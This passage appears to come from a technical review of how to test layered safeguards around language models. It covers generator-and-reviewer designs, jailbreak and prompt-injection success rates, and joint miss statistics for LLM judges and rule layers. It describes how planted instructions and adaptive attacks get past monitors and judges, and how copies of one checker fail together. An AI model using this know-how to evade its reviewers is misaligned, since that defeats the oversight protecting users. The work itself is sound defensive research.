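When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the assembled system without the guard, they succeeded on 57.3% of behaviours. They had expected 47.3%, the share that got past all six safeguards when each was attacked separately. The best of the six let through 64.7% alone, so stacking them helped, but by less than half as much as expected. None of the four pairs they assembled let through less than its better member alone.

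They attribute the gap between expected and actual results to interactions between safeguards, but randomness in the attack search could explain much of it. Two separate runs on unprotected Vicuna, each succeeding 74% of the time with a phi of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67% of behaviours. The same prediction method would therefore underestimate the success rate of attacks on a system with no safeguards by about seven percentage points, compared with gaps of 6.7 to 8.7 points for the four pairs.

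Harmless prompts, which involve no attack search, provide better evidence of interactions between safeguards. When each of the seven safeguards ran alone, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of 100 prompts. The combined system refused 83, including 23 that had not been refused with any single safeguard. Two of the safeguards change what the target model reads, and together they apparently made the model refuse more.

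Alotaibi and Ahmed's second attack got past the guard 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first attack, against which the guard had looked like the only worthwhile safeguard. Extra effort can't explain the second attack's success, because it used a median of 24 attempts per behaviour, while the first used 720. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that 81% of the second attack's attempts still failed against the guard, but 78% failed with no safeguard, so there is little evidence that the guard helped against this attack. Testing the same prompts with and without the guard might show more protection, because here the attack had adapted to the guard.

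The study covers only single-message jailbreaks against two models with seven billion parameters, so its correlations may not hold for current models or for prompt injection. It also measured correlations between safeguards, and the safeguard most like a reviewer failed too rarely under the first attack to give a useful phi coefficient. Alotaibi and Ahmed's controls would be good ones to use in a test of a generator and its reviewer, but their correlations are not a substitute for that test.

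### Changing what the reviewer sees

The following design adapts those controls to a generator and its reviewer. It is a proposal, and all its numbers are invented.

The tester prepares 200 tasks, each with an attack and the harmful action it is meant to cause. In the invoice example, the action is a transfer to a thief's account. The tester writes the action out plainly, using none of the generator's text, and shows it to the reviewer in two contexts. The hostile context contains the original invoice, including the planted instructions. In the clean context, harmless text of similar length replaces those instructions, and the invoice keeps the supplier's real details.

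The tester then runs the attacks on the generator with the reviewer switched off. Suppose the generator proposes the harmful action in 60 of the 200 tasks. The reviewer judges those 60 outputs with the same context it would have in the live system.

| What the reviewer reads | Misses in all 200 tasks | Misses in the 60 tasks where the generator failed |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared output, clean context | 16 (8%) | 9 (15%) |
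| Same prepared output, hostile text visible | 30 (15%) | 15 (25%) |
| Generator's own output, hostile text visible | Not applicable | 21 (35%) |

On the 60 tasks the generator failed, the reviewer missed 15% of the prepared outputs in the clean context, compared with 8% across all tasks. The hostile text cannot have caused the difference, because the reviewer had not seen it. Some tasks were hard for both models, perhaps because the models share a blind spot or because those tasks would be hard to check by any method.

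Adding the hostile text raised misses on those 60 tasks from 15% to 25%. Only the planted instructions had changed, so this increase measures the shared-text route. Replacing the prepared output with the one the generator wrote under attack raised misses further, to 35%. This second increase measures the relayed-text route, though other differences in wording could contribute.

The conditional miss rate is 35%, and both models failed on 21 of 200 tasks, or 10.5%. Multiplying the generator's 30% failure rate by the reviewer's 8% miss rate on prepared outputs in a clean context would have predicted a joint failure rate of 2.4%. A test that gives prepared actions directly to the checks, as *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) does, can compare checks with each other but leaves out the effects of a compromised generator.

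The clean invoice needs harmless text in place of the planted instructions because any added text can change a verdict. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) had five models judge more than 54,000 replies to harmful questions with and without five Wikipedia passages in the context. The passages were harmless and the replies stayed the same, but the verdict changed in 8.4% of cases on average. One passage was enough to cause most of the changes. If the clean invoice were shorter, the tester might mistake an effect of length or distraction for an effect of the planted instructions.

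She and her colleagues also labelled 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong, while the rest had improved. A tester should therefore compare verdicts case by case, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel in the totals.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changes such as a different output style could raise a safety judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. Besides removing the agent's explanation, the tester can therefore replace it with a neutral one in the agent's usual style. This would show how much of the explanation's effect on the reviewer comes from the presence of any explanation.

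### Harmless controls

A reviewer that blocks everything has no misses, so the test also needs harmless outputs in both contexts. For example, an agent might ignore the planted instructions and propose the correct payment to the supplier. If the reviewer blocks that payment whenever hostile text is present, it is detecting the attack instead of judging the action. An operator might accept this, but an attacker could then stop legitimate payments just by planting text.

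The tester should also set the reviewer's threshold before the test and keep it fixed across conditions. A false-alarm rate measured on one set of prompts may not hold for another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the threshold for their middle-layer probe to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their main test.

### Repeats and labels

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so one run per case is not enough. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that a single run gives the wrong safe-or-unsafe classification for 7.6% of prompts. Answers can still vary at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely next token. Alotaibi and Ahmed used this setting and got different responses to 6.3% of identical prompts, apparently because the software had grouped the requests differently.

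Collecting several verdicts on one output shows how consistent the reviewer is, and running the generator several times on one input shows how often the attack works. To compare two reviewers, the tester also needs to repeat the whole attack search against each one, which provides a baseline like the phi of 0.620. These repeats all use the same tasks, so running 200 tasks ten times gives less information than running 2,000 different tasks once.

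Retries also help attackers. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2025) reports that the average attack success rate across five hijacking tasks rose from 57% to 80% when each attack was tried 25 times. A tester who allows retries has to match each verdict with the output it judged. If the generator fails only on the third attempt and the reviewer would have missed a failure only on the ninth, no joint failure has occurred.

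Outputs need careful labelling because an automated grader may miss the same harmful ones as the reviewer. When both miss one, the tester records a successful defence instead of a joint failure, and the estimated correlation is too low. For an agent in a simulated environment, the tester can avoid relying on a grader by checking what happened, such as whether money reached an attacker's account, but text answers usually need human judgement.

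*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with human labels for 6,642 outputs produced by attempts to elicit harmful content. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. For some kinds of request, they agreed almost unanimously but were wrong, so a vote among judges is not a substitute for human checks.

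That study, however, included only outputs that another automated judge had already labelled harmful, and human labellers disagreed with most of those labels. The outputs were therefore unusually hard to judge, and the results do not show that automated judges are near chance on all outputs. The study also could not reveal harmful outputs that the first judge had missed.

The human check by Alotaibi and Ahmed found errors in the opposite direction. One of them labelled 618 responses, mostly difficult cases for the grader, and judged 494 harmful, compared with 402 under the automated labels. Substituting the human labels did not change their main result, and no pair without the guard then exceeded the baseline. Their grader had also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader classified 167 of those as harmful. Counting all 240 as safe would have lowered the measured attack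 success by seven to nine percentage points for each safeguard except the guard.

Labellers should check the outputs that the grader flagged and a random sample of those it called safe. The labellers should not know the reviewer's verdict or which context it had read.

### Attacks the reviewer has not seen

People who adjust a reviewer's instructions or threshold should not have access to the attacks in the final test. The tester should hold back whole attack strategies rather than individual prompts, because the tuning data may contain close variants of a held-back prompt. Several guards did poorly on Young's new prompts, which shows the risk of relying on public collections, although some of the new prompts may also have been harder.

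Developing attacks on some tasks and testing them on others also shows whether an attack works beyond the examples used to develop it. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute did this for office tasks, attacking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model released in October 2024 and since replaced. On the test tasks, the success rate rose from 11% with the best existing attack to 81% with attacks developed for that model. The model looked fairly safe or very unsafe depending on whether the attacks had been designed for it.

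Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same pattern in 12 published defences. The original papers reported attack success near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that rely on special prompting let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a fixed set, but more than 95% of attacks that were revised to get past them.

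Nasr and colleagues tested each defence alone and gave the attacker ample computing power, so their figures do not estimate what ordinary attackers achieve or how two checks fail together. Their results still show that a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look far stronger than it is. The 35% in the invented example would be misleading in the same way if the attacks had been revised only against the generator.

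The last stage should therefore be an adaptive attack on the complete system, with the reviewer enabled and success judged by the final outcome. The attacker should know whatever a real attacker could learn, including the policy and any feedback the system returns after a rejection. If an agent can rephrase a rejected action and try again, the test should allow that.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a protocol of this kind for checks on agents' actions. The protocol gives the attacker the policy and measures successful attacks, how useful the agent remains compared with an undefended one, how often the system asks a person for approval, and the overhead of checking. The frequency of approval requests matters because a system could miss fewer attacks by escalating almost everything.

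Testers should state the attacker's methods and number of attempts. After 300 failed attempts on the full system around Llama-2, Alotaibi and Ahmed reported that they had found no successful attack within their search budget. Another attacker, or the same one with more attempts, might still find one.

### Recording what each model saw

A joint failure is hard to explain without the exact text that reached each model. The tester should save the complete inputs and outputs, including instructions, retrieved documents and tool results, along with the reviewer's score, threshold and verdict. The tester should also record whether the action reached the reviewer, since a sandbox or rule layer may have handled it first. If a length limit cut the planted instructions from the reviewer's input, a correct verdict doesn't show whether the reviewer can resist them.

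The log should include the model version that ran. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) uses a single generator so that every reviewer judges identical outputs, which is a good way to keep differences between generators out of the comparison. But it records only the model setting requested, not the version the provider served. If a provider updates a model during a test, the update may cause a difference between two conditions.

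Failed calls to the reviewer and unreadable verdicts need their own category, because counting them as the reviewer's misses would confuse a software fault with a bad judgement. The surrounding software may allow or block an output when the reviewer times out, and the test's final result should match what the live system does.

### When almost nothing fails

Correlation between the two models' failures is harder to measure when the models rarely fail. If one never fails in the test, phi is undefined. If each fails on two cases out of 100, phi is about −0.02 when they share no failures, 0.49 when they share one and 1 when they share both. A single case can change the conclusion from no correlation to a strong one.

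Alotaibi and Ahmed's phi estimates for Llama-2 varied widely when few attacks succeeded. Without safeguards, the first attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 behaviours, and the three baseline phi values ranged from 0.171 to 0.504. The guard let through about 1% of attacks, and phi across its repeated runs was −0.014, −0.010 and 0.704. They describe measuring effective safeguards as an open problem.

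The conditional miss rate has the same difficulty. Suppose the generator fails in 1% of attacks and the reviewer misses 10% of those failures. A thousand attacks would give about ten harmful outputs and one miss. The reviewer might catch all ten, but a reviewer that misses a quarter of harmful outputs would also do so about 6% of the time. The tester would need around 20,000 attacks to expect 20 joint failures. Trajectory Labs' test had the same problem with the Claude models.

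A tester can give the reviewer more failures to judge by using a weaker generator or inserting prepared harmful outputs, but neither method shows how the reviewer handles the real generator's rare failures. Stronger attacks on the real generator are more relevant, although the test then measures how often those attacks succeed rather than how often existing ones do.

Another approach is to make a less safe version of the generator and correct the estimate for the difference. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by altering a model's activations so that it produces harmful outputs more often. It then weights each output by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the altered model, so an output that is common in the altered model but rare in the original counts for little. This can estimate a rare failure rate with far fewer samples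 than running the original model repeatedly.

In principle, a tester could show the reviewer these harmful outputs and use the same weights to estimate its conditional miss rate. The method needs access to the model's activations and output probabilities. It estimates failures for a given input, so the tester still has to choose the attacks. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can become unstable or collapse when the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that matters in the original. If the reviewer's misses are concentrated in those failures, the estimated conditional miss rate would be too low.

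## Calculating the joint failure rate and reading it

Testing two checks on the same harmful cases gives four counts: cases both missed, cases only the first missed, cases only the second missed, and cases both caught. All the usual measures of correlated failure come from these counts. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, an October 2026 preprint by Chenglin Yang of the University of Lancashire, reports enough of them for a worked example. Yang showed 560 harmful agent actions to a rule layer and to four reviewer language models, which the preprint calls judges.

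### The measures, worked on real counts

Two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5, each missed 59 actions, or 10.5%. They missed 29 of the same ones. (These counts treat a request for human review as a catch.)

| | Opus missed | Opus caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku missed | 29 | 30 | 59 |
| Haiku caught | 30 | 471 | 501 |
| Total | 59 | 501 | 560 |

The rule layer missed 75 actions, or 13.4%, but only 7 of those also got past Opus.

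| | Opus missed | Opus caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules missed | 7 | 68 | 75 |
| Rules caught | 52 | 433 | 485 |
| Total | 59 | 501 | 560 |

The joint miss rate is the top-left count divided by 560, which gives 5.2% for the two judges and 1.3% for the rules and Opus. The conditional miss rate is the same count divided by the number of actions one check missed. Opus missed 29 of the 59 actions that Haiku missed (49%), but only 7 of the 75 that the rules missed (9%). Opus's overall miss rate was 10.5%, so its miss rate was nearly five times as high on actions Haiku had missed and almost the same on actions the rules had missed.

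Multiplying the separate miss rates predicts 6.2 joint misses for the two judges and 7.9 for the rules and Opus. The ratio of observed to predicted joint misses is 4.7 for the judges and 0.9 for the rules and Opus. This ratio is easy to explain, but its maximum is low when checks are weak. If two checks each miss 70% of cases, it cannot exceed about 1.4, even if they miss exactly the same cases.

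If $a$ is the number of cases both checks missed, $b$ and $c$ are the numbers only one missed, and $d$ is the number both caught, then

$$\phi = \frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Phi is 0.43 for the two judges and −0.02 for the rules and Opus. If $p_1$ is the smaller miss rate, the highest attainable phi is

$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}$$

Yang also converts the joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". Imagine a series of independent checks that all have the same miss rate, equal to the geometric mean of the two real ones (the square root of their product). The measure is the number of these checks that would produce the observed joint rate:

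$$n = \frac{\ln P(\text{both miss})}{\ln\sqrt{p_1p_2}}$$

Two independent checks have an $n$ of 2. Haiku and Opus have an $n$ of about 1.3, and the rules and Opus have an $n$ of about 2.1. Two checks cannot jointly miss more cases than the better one misses alone, so $n$ is at least $\ln p_1/\ln\sqrt{p_1p_2}$, where $p_1$ is the better check's miss rate and $p_2$ is the other's. This minimum is 1 if the miss rates are equal and higher if they differ.

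A third pair shows why the limits matter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 missed only 8 actions, and Haiku missed 6 of those 8.

| Measure | Haiku and Opus | Rules and Opus | GPT-5.5 and Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint misses | 29 | 7 | 6 |
| Joint misses predicted by multiplication | 6.2 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Observed divided by predicted | 4.7 | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| Phi | 0.43 | −0.02 | 0.25 |
| Highest possible phi | 1 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
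| Multiplication-equivalent layers | 1.32 | 2.06 | 1.40 |
| Lowest possible number of layers | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.31 |

The phi for GPT-5.5 and Haiku is 72% of its maximum, compared with 43% for Haiku and Opus, and their number of layers is barely above its minimum. They seem less correlated than Haiku and Opus when phi or the number of layers is read without those limits. GPT-5.5 and Haiku have the fewest joint misses because GPT-5.5 missed so few actions. Haiku caught only two of those.

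The number of layers also does not measure how good the checks are. Two checks that each miss 60% of cases independently would have an $n$ of 2 but still let 36% through, so $n$ cannot replace the joint miss rate.

A live test of a generator and its reviewer can fill only the half of a two-by-two table where the generator failed. That is enough to calculate the joint failure rate and the conditional miss rate, but not phi or the number of layers. In the invented test described earlier, prepared outputs supply the other half. The reviewer missed 9 of them in the 60 tasks where the generator had failed and 7 in the other 140, which gives a phi of 0.17, where the maximum possible is 0.45. This phi measures only the tendency of both models to fail on the same tasks, so the joint failure rate still has to come from the live outputs.

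### What Yang tested

The 560 harmful actions came from three sets, which also contained 379 harmless actions and 180 that deserved only a warning. The judges read each proposed action, such as a shell command, without its human-written description, because many descriptions revealed the danger.

| Set | Harmful actions | Missed by the rule layer |
|---|---|---|
| The rule layer's own benchmark | 129 | 6.2% |
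| Later cases from the same project | 344 | 6.1% |
| Outside set, mainly cloud services and software supply chains | 87 | 52.9% |

The rule layer is the default rule set of AgentTrust, a program that checks an agent's actions before they run. Yang (2026), who wrote *AgentTrust* alone, offers commercial licences for the program and so has a stake in the rule layer. All three sets also come from that project. The project team used the first to tune the rules, and when a case in the second exposed a missing rule, the team added the rule and kept the case. The 6% miss rates are therefore a poor guide to performance on new actions. The outside set contains actions that the default rules don't cover, so 52.9% may be too high for actions they do cover.

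That interest could bias the work towards finding that rules and judges miss different actions, which supports AgentTrust's combination of the two. It does not explain why the judges' misses overlap. The preprint also reports the poor result on the outside set and lists seven conclusions that Yang withdrew during the analysis.

Phi between the rule layer and each of the four judges was between −0.04 and 0.04, and each pair counted as 1.80 to 2.13 layers. For the six pairs of judges, phi was between 0.15 and 0.60, and each pair counted as 1.21 to 1.57 layers. A fifth judge, from DeepSeek, overlapped with the other judges about as much as the Claude models did with one another.

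The low correlation between rules and judges partly results from pooling the three sets. The rule layer had 46 of its 75 misses in the outside set, where Opus missed only one action. Multiplying the two miss rates within each set and adding up the expected counts predicts about four joint misses for this pair, compared with eight from the pooled rates, and the pair actually had seven. The same adjustment raises the pair's odds ratio from 0.86 to 2.18. This ratio is the odds that Opus misses an action the rules missed, divided by the odds that it misses one they caught. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence, and with so few joint misses, neither value differs reliably from 1. The correlations between judges generally persisted within the sets.

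Yang tried to establish independence directly and could not. The test required the confidence interval for the odds ratio to lie between 0.5 and 2, but the interval for each of the four pairings of the rules with a judge extended beyond that range. All four pairings met a looser criterion, a phi below 0.30. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also met it, although Sonnet missed five of the eight cases that GPT-5.5 missed and their odds ratio is above 8. The looser criterion therefore could not be used to distinguish independent pairs from correlated ones.

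Every check missed most of the 558 risky shell scripts from RedCode-Exec, a collection by another team. When rules were combined with a judge, their misses were about halfway between independence and complete overlap. The misses of paired judges were closer to complete overlap.

A check's own accuracy poorly predicted what it added to the others. Yang took each group of three judges and counted how many of their joint misses another check would have caught, treating requests for human review as misses. The rule layer caught 17 to 28, depending on the group, and the remaining judge caught 0 to 13. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught none of the joint misses.

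These results assume that both checks read every action. In the version of AgentTrust that Yang describes, the judge is optional and reads an action only if the rules warn about it or request review. A harmful action that the rules allow outright never reaches the judge, so this version could let through more than seven of the 560.

No attacker adapted to the checks during the test. Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and that text in an action can manipulate a judge. The study also used prepared actions, so it does not measure failures that a reviewer shares with its generator.

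### Adjusting for difficulty

To estimate how much of the overlap comes from some cases being harder than others, a tester can sort the cases into groups of similar difficulty. Multiplying the two miss rates in each group together, and then by the number of cases in the group, gives its predicted joint misses. The sum across groups is the number of joint misses that difficulty alone would produce.

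Suppose that 80 of the 560 actions are hard to judge, and that Haiku and Opus each miss 37 of those and 22 of the other 480. This split is invented, but the total of 59 misses per judge is real. If the judges fail independently within each group, they would both miss about 18 actions, 17 of them hard (37 × 37 ÷ 80) and one easier (22 × 22 ÷ 480). Multiplying their overall miss rates gives an expected 6 joint misses, and the actual count was 29. Difficulty would then explain 12 of the 23 excess joint misses, or about half.

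The result depends on how the tester measures difficulty. Yang scored each action by the share of other checks that missed it, leaving out the pair under study so that its own errors could not affect the score. These are the shares of the judges' excess joint misses that the adjustment attributed to difficulty:

| Checks used to score difficulty | Review requests counted as catches | Review requests counted as misses |
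|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| The other two judges and the rule layer | 31.8% | 48.1% |

Yang thinks adding the rule layer lowers the share because the layer's misses give little information about what judges find hard. The higher figures may also be wrong. Two judges provide only three possible scores, so actions with the same score can still differ in difficulty, and the adjustment may remove too little. But if all four judges share a blind spot, actions that exploit it will look difficult, and the adjustment will count a shared weakness as difficulty. Yang concludes that the data cannot determine the share and that the unexplained remainder is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

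The preprint also tests whether a shared weakness to disguised commands could explain why judges fail together. Pairs of judges jointly missed actions that encoded a command or expressed it indirectly less often than they jointly missed other actions. No pair jointly missed more than three of the disguised actions, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

Other researchers have had the same difficulty separating the causes. *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026) is an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study of seven safeguards. In that version, the pairs that stayed correlated after adjustment changed with the method of labelling outputs or setting thresholds. Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues then stopped attributing the correlation to a particular mechanism. In the revised study, Alotaibi and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that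 estimated a separate difficulty for each behaviour. Difficulty accounted for 83% of the average phi in that model, compared with 71% under the simpler adjustment described earlier.

### Deciding whether an escalation is a catch

The checks in Yang's test could allow an action, warn about it, block it or escalate it to a person. A warning on a harmful action counts as a miss because the action still goes ahead. An escalation is harder to classify because the result depends on the person's decision, and the study included no human reviewers. GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while the other judges escalated between 2 and 17 and the rule layer escalated 3.

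Yang calculated the results both ways and reports that the choice reversed five conclusions:

| Result | Escalations counted as catches | Escalations counted as misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Phi between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which rules and a judge did significantly better than two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
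| Harmful actions GPT-5.5 caught after the other three judges missed them | 21 | 13 |
| Layers in pairs that include GPT-5.5 | 1.40, 1.40, 1.57 | 1.34, 1.34, 1.44 |

Some of these results do not fully reverse. GPT-5.5 still has the lowest miss rate of the four judges when escalations count as misses, with 55 misses to Opus's 61. But counting escalations as catches made GPT-5.5 look better in all five cases, and an escalation catches nothing in a system where nobody reads it.

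A tester can report each outcome separately instead of choosing whether to count escalations as misses. Of 560 actions, GPT-5.5 allowed or only warned about 8, escalated 47 and blocked 505. If an operator's staff wrongly approved a fifth of escalated actions (an invented rate), about 9 of the 47 would go ahead. Adding the 8 that GPT-5.5 didn't stop gives a miss rate of 3.1%. The approval rate should be measured on actions the judge escalated, since people may also find those harder than average.

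Software faults can look like escalations too. AgentTrust requests human review when its judge is unreachable or the program itself fails. If a tester counted every request as a catch, an outage would raise the judge's apparent detection rate.

### Checking which model gave the verdicts

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but the provider served Claude Opus 4.8 for 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the substitution was the model name logged with each call. The "Opus" results in the earlier tables therefore combine two models.

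The older model judged 79% of the harmful actions in the outside set but only 32% of those in the rule layer's own benchmark, so the change of model could have caused any difference between the sets. Yang had planned to use only the version that served most batches, but this would have left 279 harmful actions, with only 18 from the outside set. The preprint instead keeps all the verdicts and reports the two versions separately. Phi with the rule layer was close to zero for both versions.

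Yang later repeated the test with the model version fixed on every call. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions, while Sonnet 5 had missed 95 in the main test. The same version could also behave differently under different test conditions, as Sonnet 4.6 gave 76 false alarms on 379 harmless actions, compared with 6 in an older collection that Yang had recorded under that version. The number of layers changed much less. With escalations counted as misses, pairs of judges counted as 1.20 to 1.37 layers (1.22 to 1.44 in the main test), and the rules with a judge counted as 1.88 to 2.18 (1.86 to 2.09 in the main test).

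The overlap between checks may therefore be more stable than their miss rates. An operator still needs current miss rates, because the number of harmful actions that get through depends on both.

### Intervals for rare joint misses

A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty a small number of joint misses leaves. Yang uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which works with small counts. For 560 cases it gives these 95% intervals:

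| Joint misses | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.04% to 1.3% |
| 7 | 1.3% | 0.5% to 2.6% |
| 29 | 5.2% | 3.5% to 7.4% |

The interval's upper limit is about twice its lower limit with 29 joint misses, five times with 7, and thirty times with 2. For the rules and Opus, the interval corresponds to 3 to 14 joint misses in 560 actions, whereas independence predicts about 8. The data are therefore consistent with a joint rate from about a third of the prediction to nearly twice it, and with a number of layers from 1.72 to 2.48.

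None of the 129 harmful actions in the rule layer's own benchmark got past both the rules and any judge, but with a sample that size, the upper limit on the joint failure rate is still 2.8%. The rules missed only eight actions. A judge with an independent miss rate of 10% would miss fewer than one of those eight on average, so finding no joint misses is weak evidence of anything unusual about the pair.

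These intervals assume the cases are a random sample of the inputs the system will face, so they do not account for an attacker who chooses the inputs.

### Repeated runs of one scenario

The intervals also require independent cases, and repeated runs of one scenario are not independent. In the statistical model that Alotaibi and colleagues fitted, the choice of behaviour accounted for 69% of the variation in attack success.

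If a tester runs $N$ scenarios $m$ times each, and the correlation between runs is $r$, the effective number of independent cases for estimating an average success rate is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)r}$$

If $r$ is 0.62, the average for the baseline runs described earlier, three runs of 100 behaviours are equivalent to about 134 independent cases instead of 300. Even unlimited runs would be equivalent to only about 161. If the runs in Trajectory Labs' test of coding agents were equally correlated, its 720 runs across 72 scenarios would be equivalent to about 109 independent cases. Nobody has published the correlation for that test, so the true number of equivalent cases could be higher or lower.

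Repeated runs also affect the upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. None of 300 attacks, three runs for each of 100 behaviours, got past the full set of safeguards around Llama-2. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper limit would be 1.2%. If all three runs of a behaviour always had the same result, there would be only 100 independent observations and the limit would be 3.6%. Alotaibi and colleagues treat three runs of 100 behaviours as 300 separate observations when testing whether assembled safeguards performed worse than predicted, so the p-values from those tests may be too small. A common solution is to resample whole behaviours, with all their runs, when calculating an interval.

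### When the correlation is only an assumption

Some papers put a correlation into a formula without measuring it. Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, proposes seven layers of defence for government chatbots and estimates how often a gradual, multi-message attack would get past four of them. The estimated chances for the individual layers are 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%, with the 5% for human reviewers. Multiplying them gives 0.045%. Patil then allows for correlated failures with

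$$P = P_{\text{independent}}^{\,1-\rho}\times P_{\text{worst layer}}^{\,\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is a number that the analyst chooses between 0 for independence and 1 for complete correlation. The results printed in the paper do not match the formula, if the worst layer is the one that lets through 30%:

| Assumed $\rho$ | Printed result | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
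| 0.7 | 8.2% | 4.3% |

The printed 8.2% is also impossible with these inputs, because an attack that gets past all four layers has to get past the human reviewers, who let through only 5%. The formula itself gives a rate above 5% when $\rho$ is above about 0.72.

Even with the arithmetic corrected, the result would still be an estimate, because $\rho$ and the four probabilities are all estimates. Patil acknowledges that $\rho$ needs measuring, but the paper's simulation cannot fully measure it because its code builds in part of the correlation. When the filter that analyses meaning detects little sign of an attack, the code halves any increase in another layer's risk score for the conversation.

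The simulation's counts still show how far the actual joint failure rate can be from the product of the individual rates. The meaning filter missed 121 of 416 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. An anomaly detector caught 70 of the 416, so it would have caught about 20 of the 121 if the two had failed independently. In fact, all the other simulated layers together, including the anomaly detector, caught only one of the 121. The anomaly detector calculates several of its inputs from the meaning filter's scores, so it had little chance of catching what the filter missed.

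## Choosing reviewers that fail on different inputs

An operator choosing a reviewer can reuse the generator's own model, use another model from its family, use one from another company, or add a different kind of check, such as a rule layer. Each option will probably share fewer of the generator's failures than the one before it. The available studies mostly agree, but models from different companies share more failures than one might hope. Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary questions rather than attacks.

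### Asking the same model again

A language model can give different verdicts on the same text, so an operator could show a draft to several copies of one model and count the votes. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tried this on a customer service chatbot that held a password and was told never to reveal anything about it. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old, and one attack prompt made it leak the password in 11 of 50 tries. The checkers, which also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, read the attack and the reply. If too few approved, the chatbot wrote a new reply for them to judge.

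To predict how panels of different sizes would perform, Watts and Sokol ran 50 checks on each of the 50 replies. The checkers approved in 18.4% of checks on leaks and 95.3% of checks on safe replies. The first of two estimators uses only these averages. If $a_b$ is the approval rate on leaks, the chance that a leak gets at least $k$ approvals from $n$ checkers is

$$p_b=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}a_b^{\,i}(1-a_b)^{n-i}$$

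The same formula with the approval rate on safe replies gives $p_g$. If a share $b$ of all replies are leaks, the share of accepted replies that are leaks is

$$\frac{b\,p_b}{b\,p_b+(1-b)\,p_g}$$

This estimator assumes that every leak is equally convincing. The second estimator gives each reply its own approval rate and uses it to calculate $p_j$, the chance that the panel accepts reply $j$. With $b_j$ equal to 1 for a leak and 0 for a safe reply, the predicted failure rate is

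$$\frac{\sum_j b_j\,p_j}{\sum_j p_j}$$

A hypothetical example shows why the two can differ. Suppose checkers approve two of the eleven leaks 90% of the time and the other nine 2.5% of the time, so the average is still 18.4%. A panel of six that needs three approvals would accept 18% of leaks, because the two convincing ones nearly always get through. If all eleven were equally convincing, it would accept 8%. Requiring all six approvals would still let through about 10%, whereas the first estimator gives about four in 100,000.

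A leak that gets past one checker tends to get past the others because the checkers are copies of one model reading the same text under the same instructions, so their verdicts on it differ only by chance. The leaks themselves may vary much more in how hard they are to detect, since a reply that prints the password is easy to recognise and one that hints at its letters may not be. Eckhardt and Lee described the same variation in difficulty among inputs.

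Watts and Sokol then ran a panel of six checkers until it had accepted 1,000 replies. Of these, 32 were leaks, a failure rate of 3.2% with a 95% interval of 2.3% to 4.5%. The first estimator had predicted 2.2% and the second 4.2%.

The paper states that the panel needed four approvals, but its formula gives 2.2% for three approvals and about 0.35% for four. A second experiment, on a maths problem, has the same discrepancy. Its stated prediction of 15.5% matches three approvals, while four would give 3.7%. The panel in that experiment accepted 1,000 of 2,405 answers, or 41.6%, which is much closer to the 42.8% expected with three approvals than to the 31.5% expected with four. The error is therefore probably in the stated threshold, not the predictions.

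The chatbot also leaked less often in the main run than in the preliminary one. The panel rejected 137 replies, one of them wrongly, so there were 168 leaks in 1,137 replies (15%, compared with 22% earlier). This makes the first estimator look better than it was. The share of leaks that the panel accepted is a fairer comparison:

| | Share of leaks accepted |
|---|---|
| One checker, average over 11 leaks | 18.4% |
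| First estimator, three approvals | 8.0% |
| Second estimator, implied by its 4.2% prediction | about 16% |
| Panel of six, as observed | 19.0% (32 of 168) |

Six checkers with this threshold caught no more leaks than one checker would have, but they reduced false alarms. The panel rejected only one of 969 safe replies, while a single checker would have rejected nearly 5%. A stricter threshold would catch more leaks, but Watts and Sokol chose a loose one so that 1,000 accepted replies would include enough failures to count.

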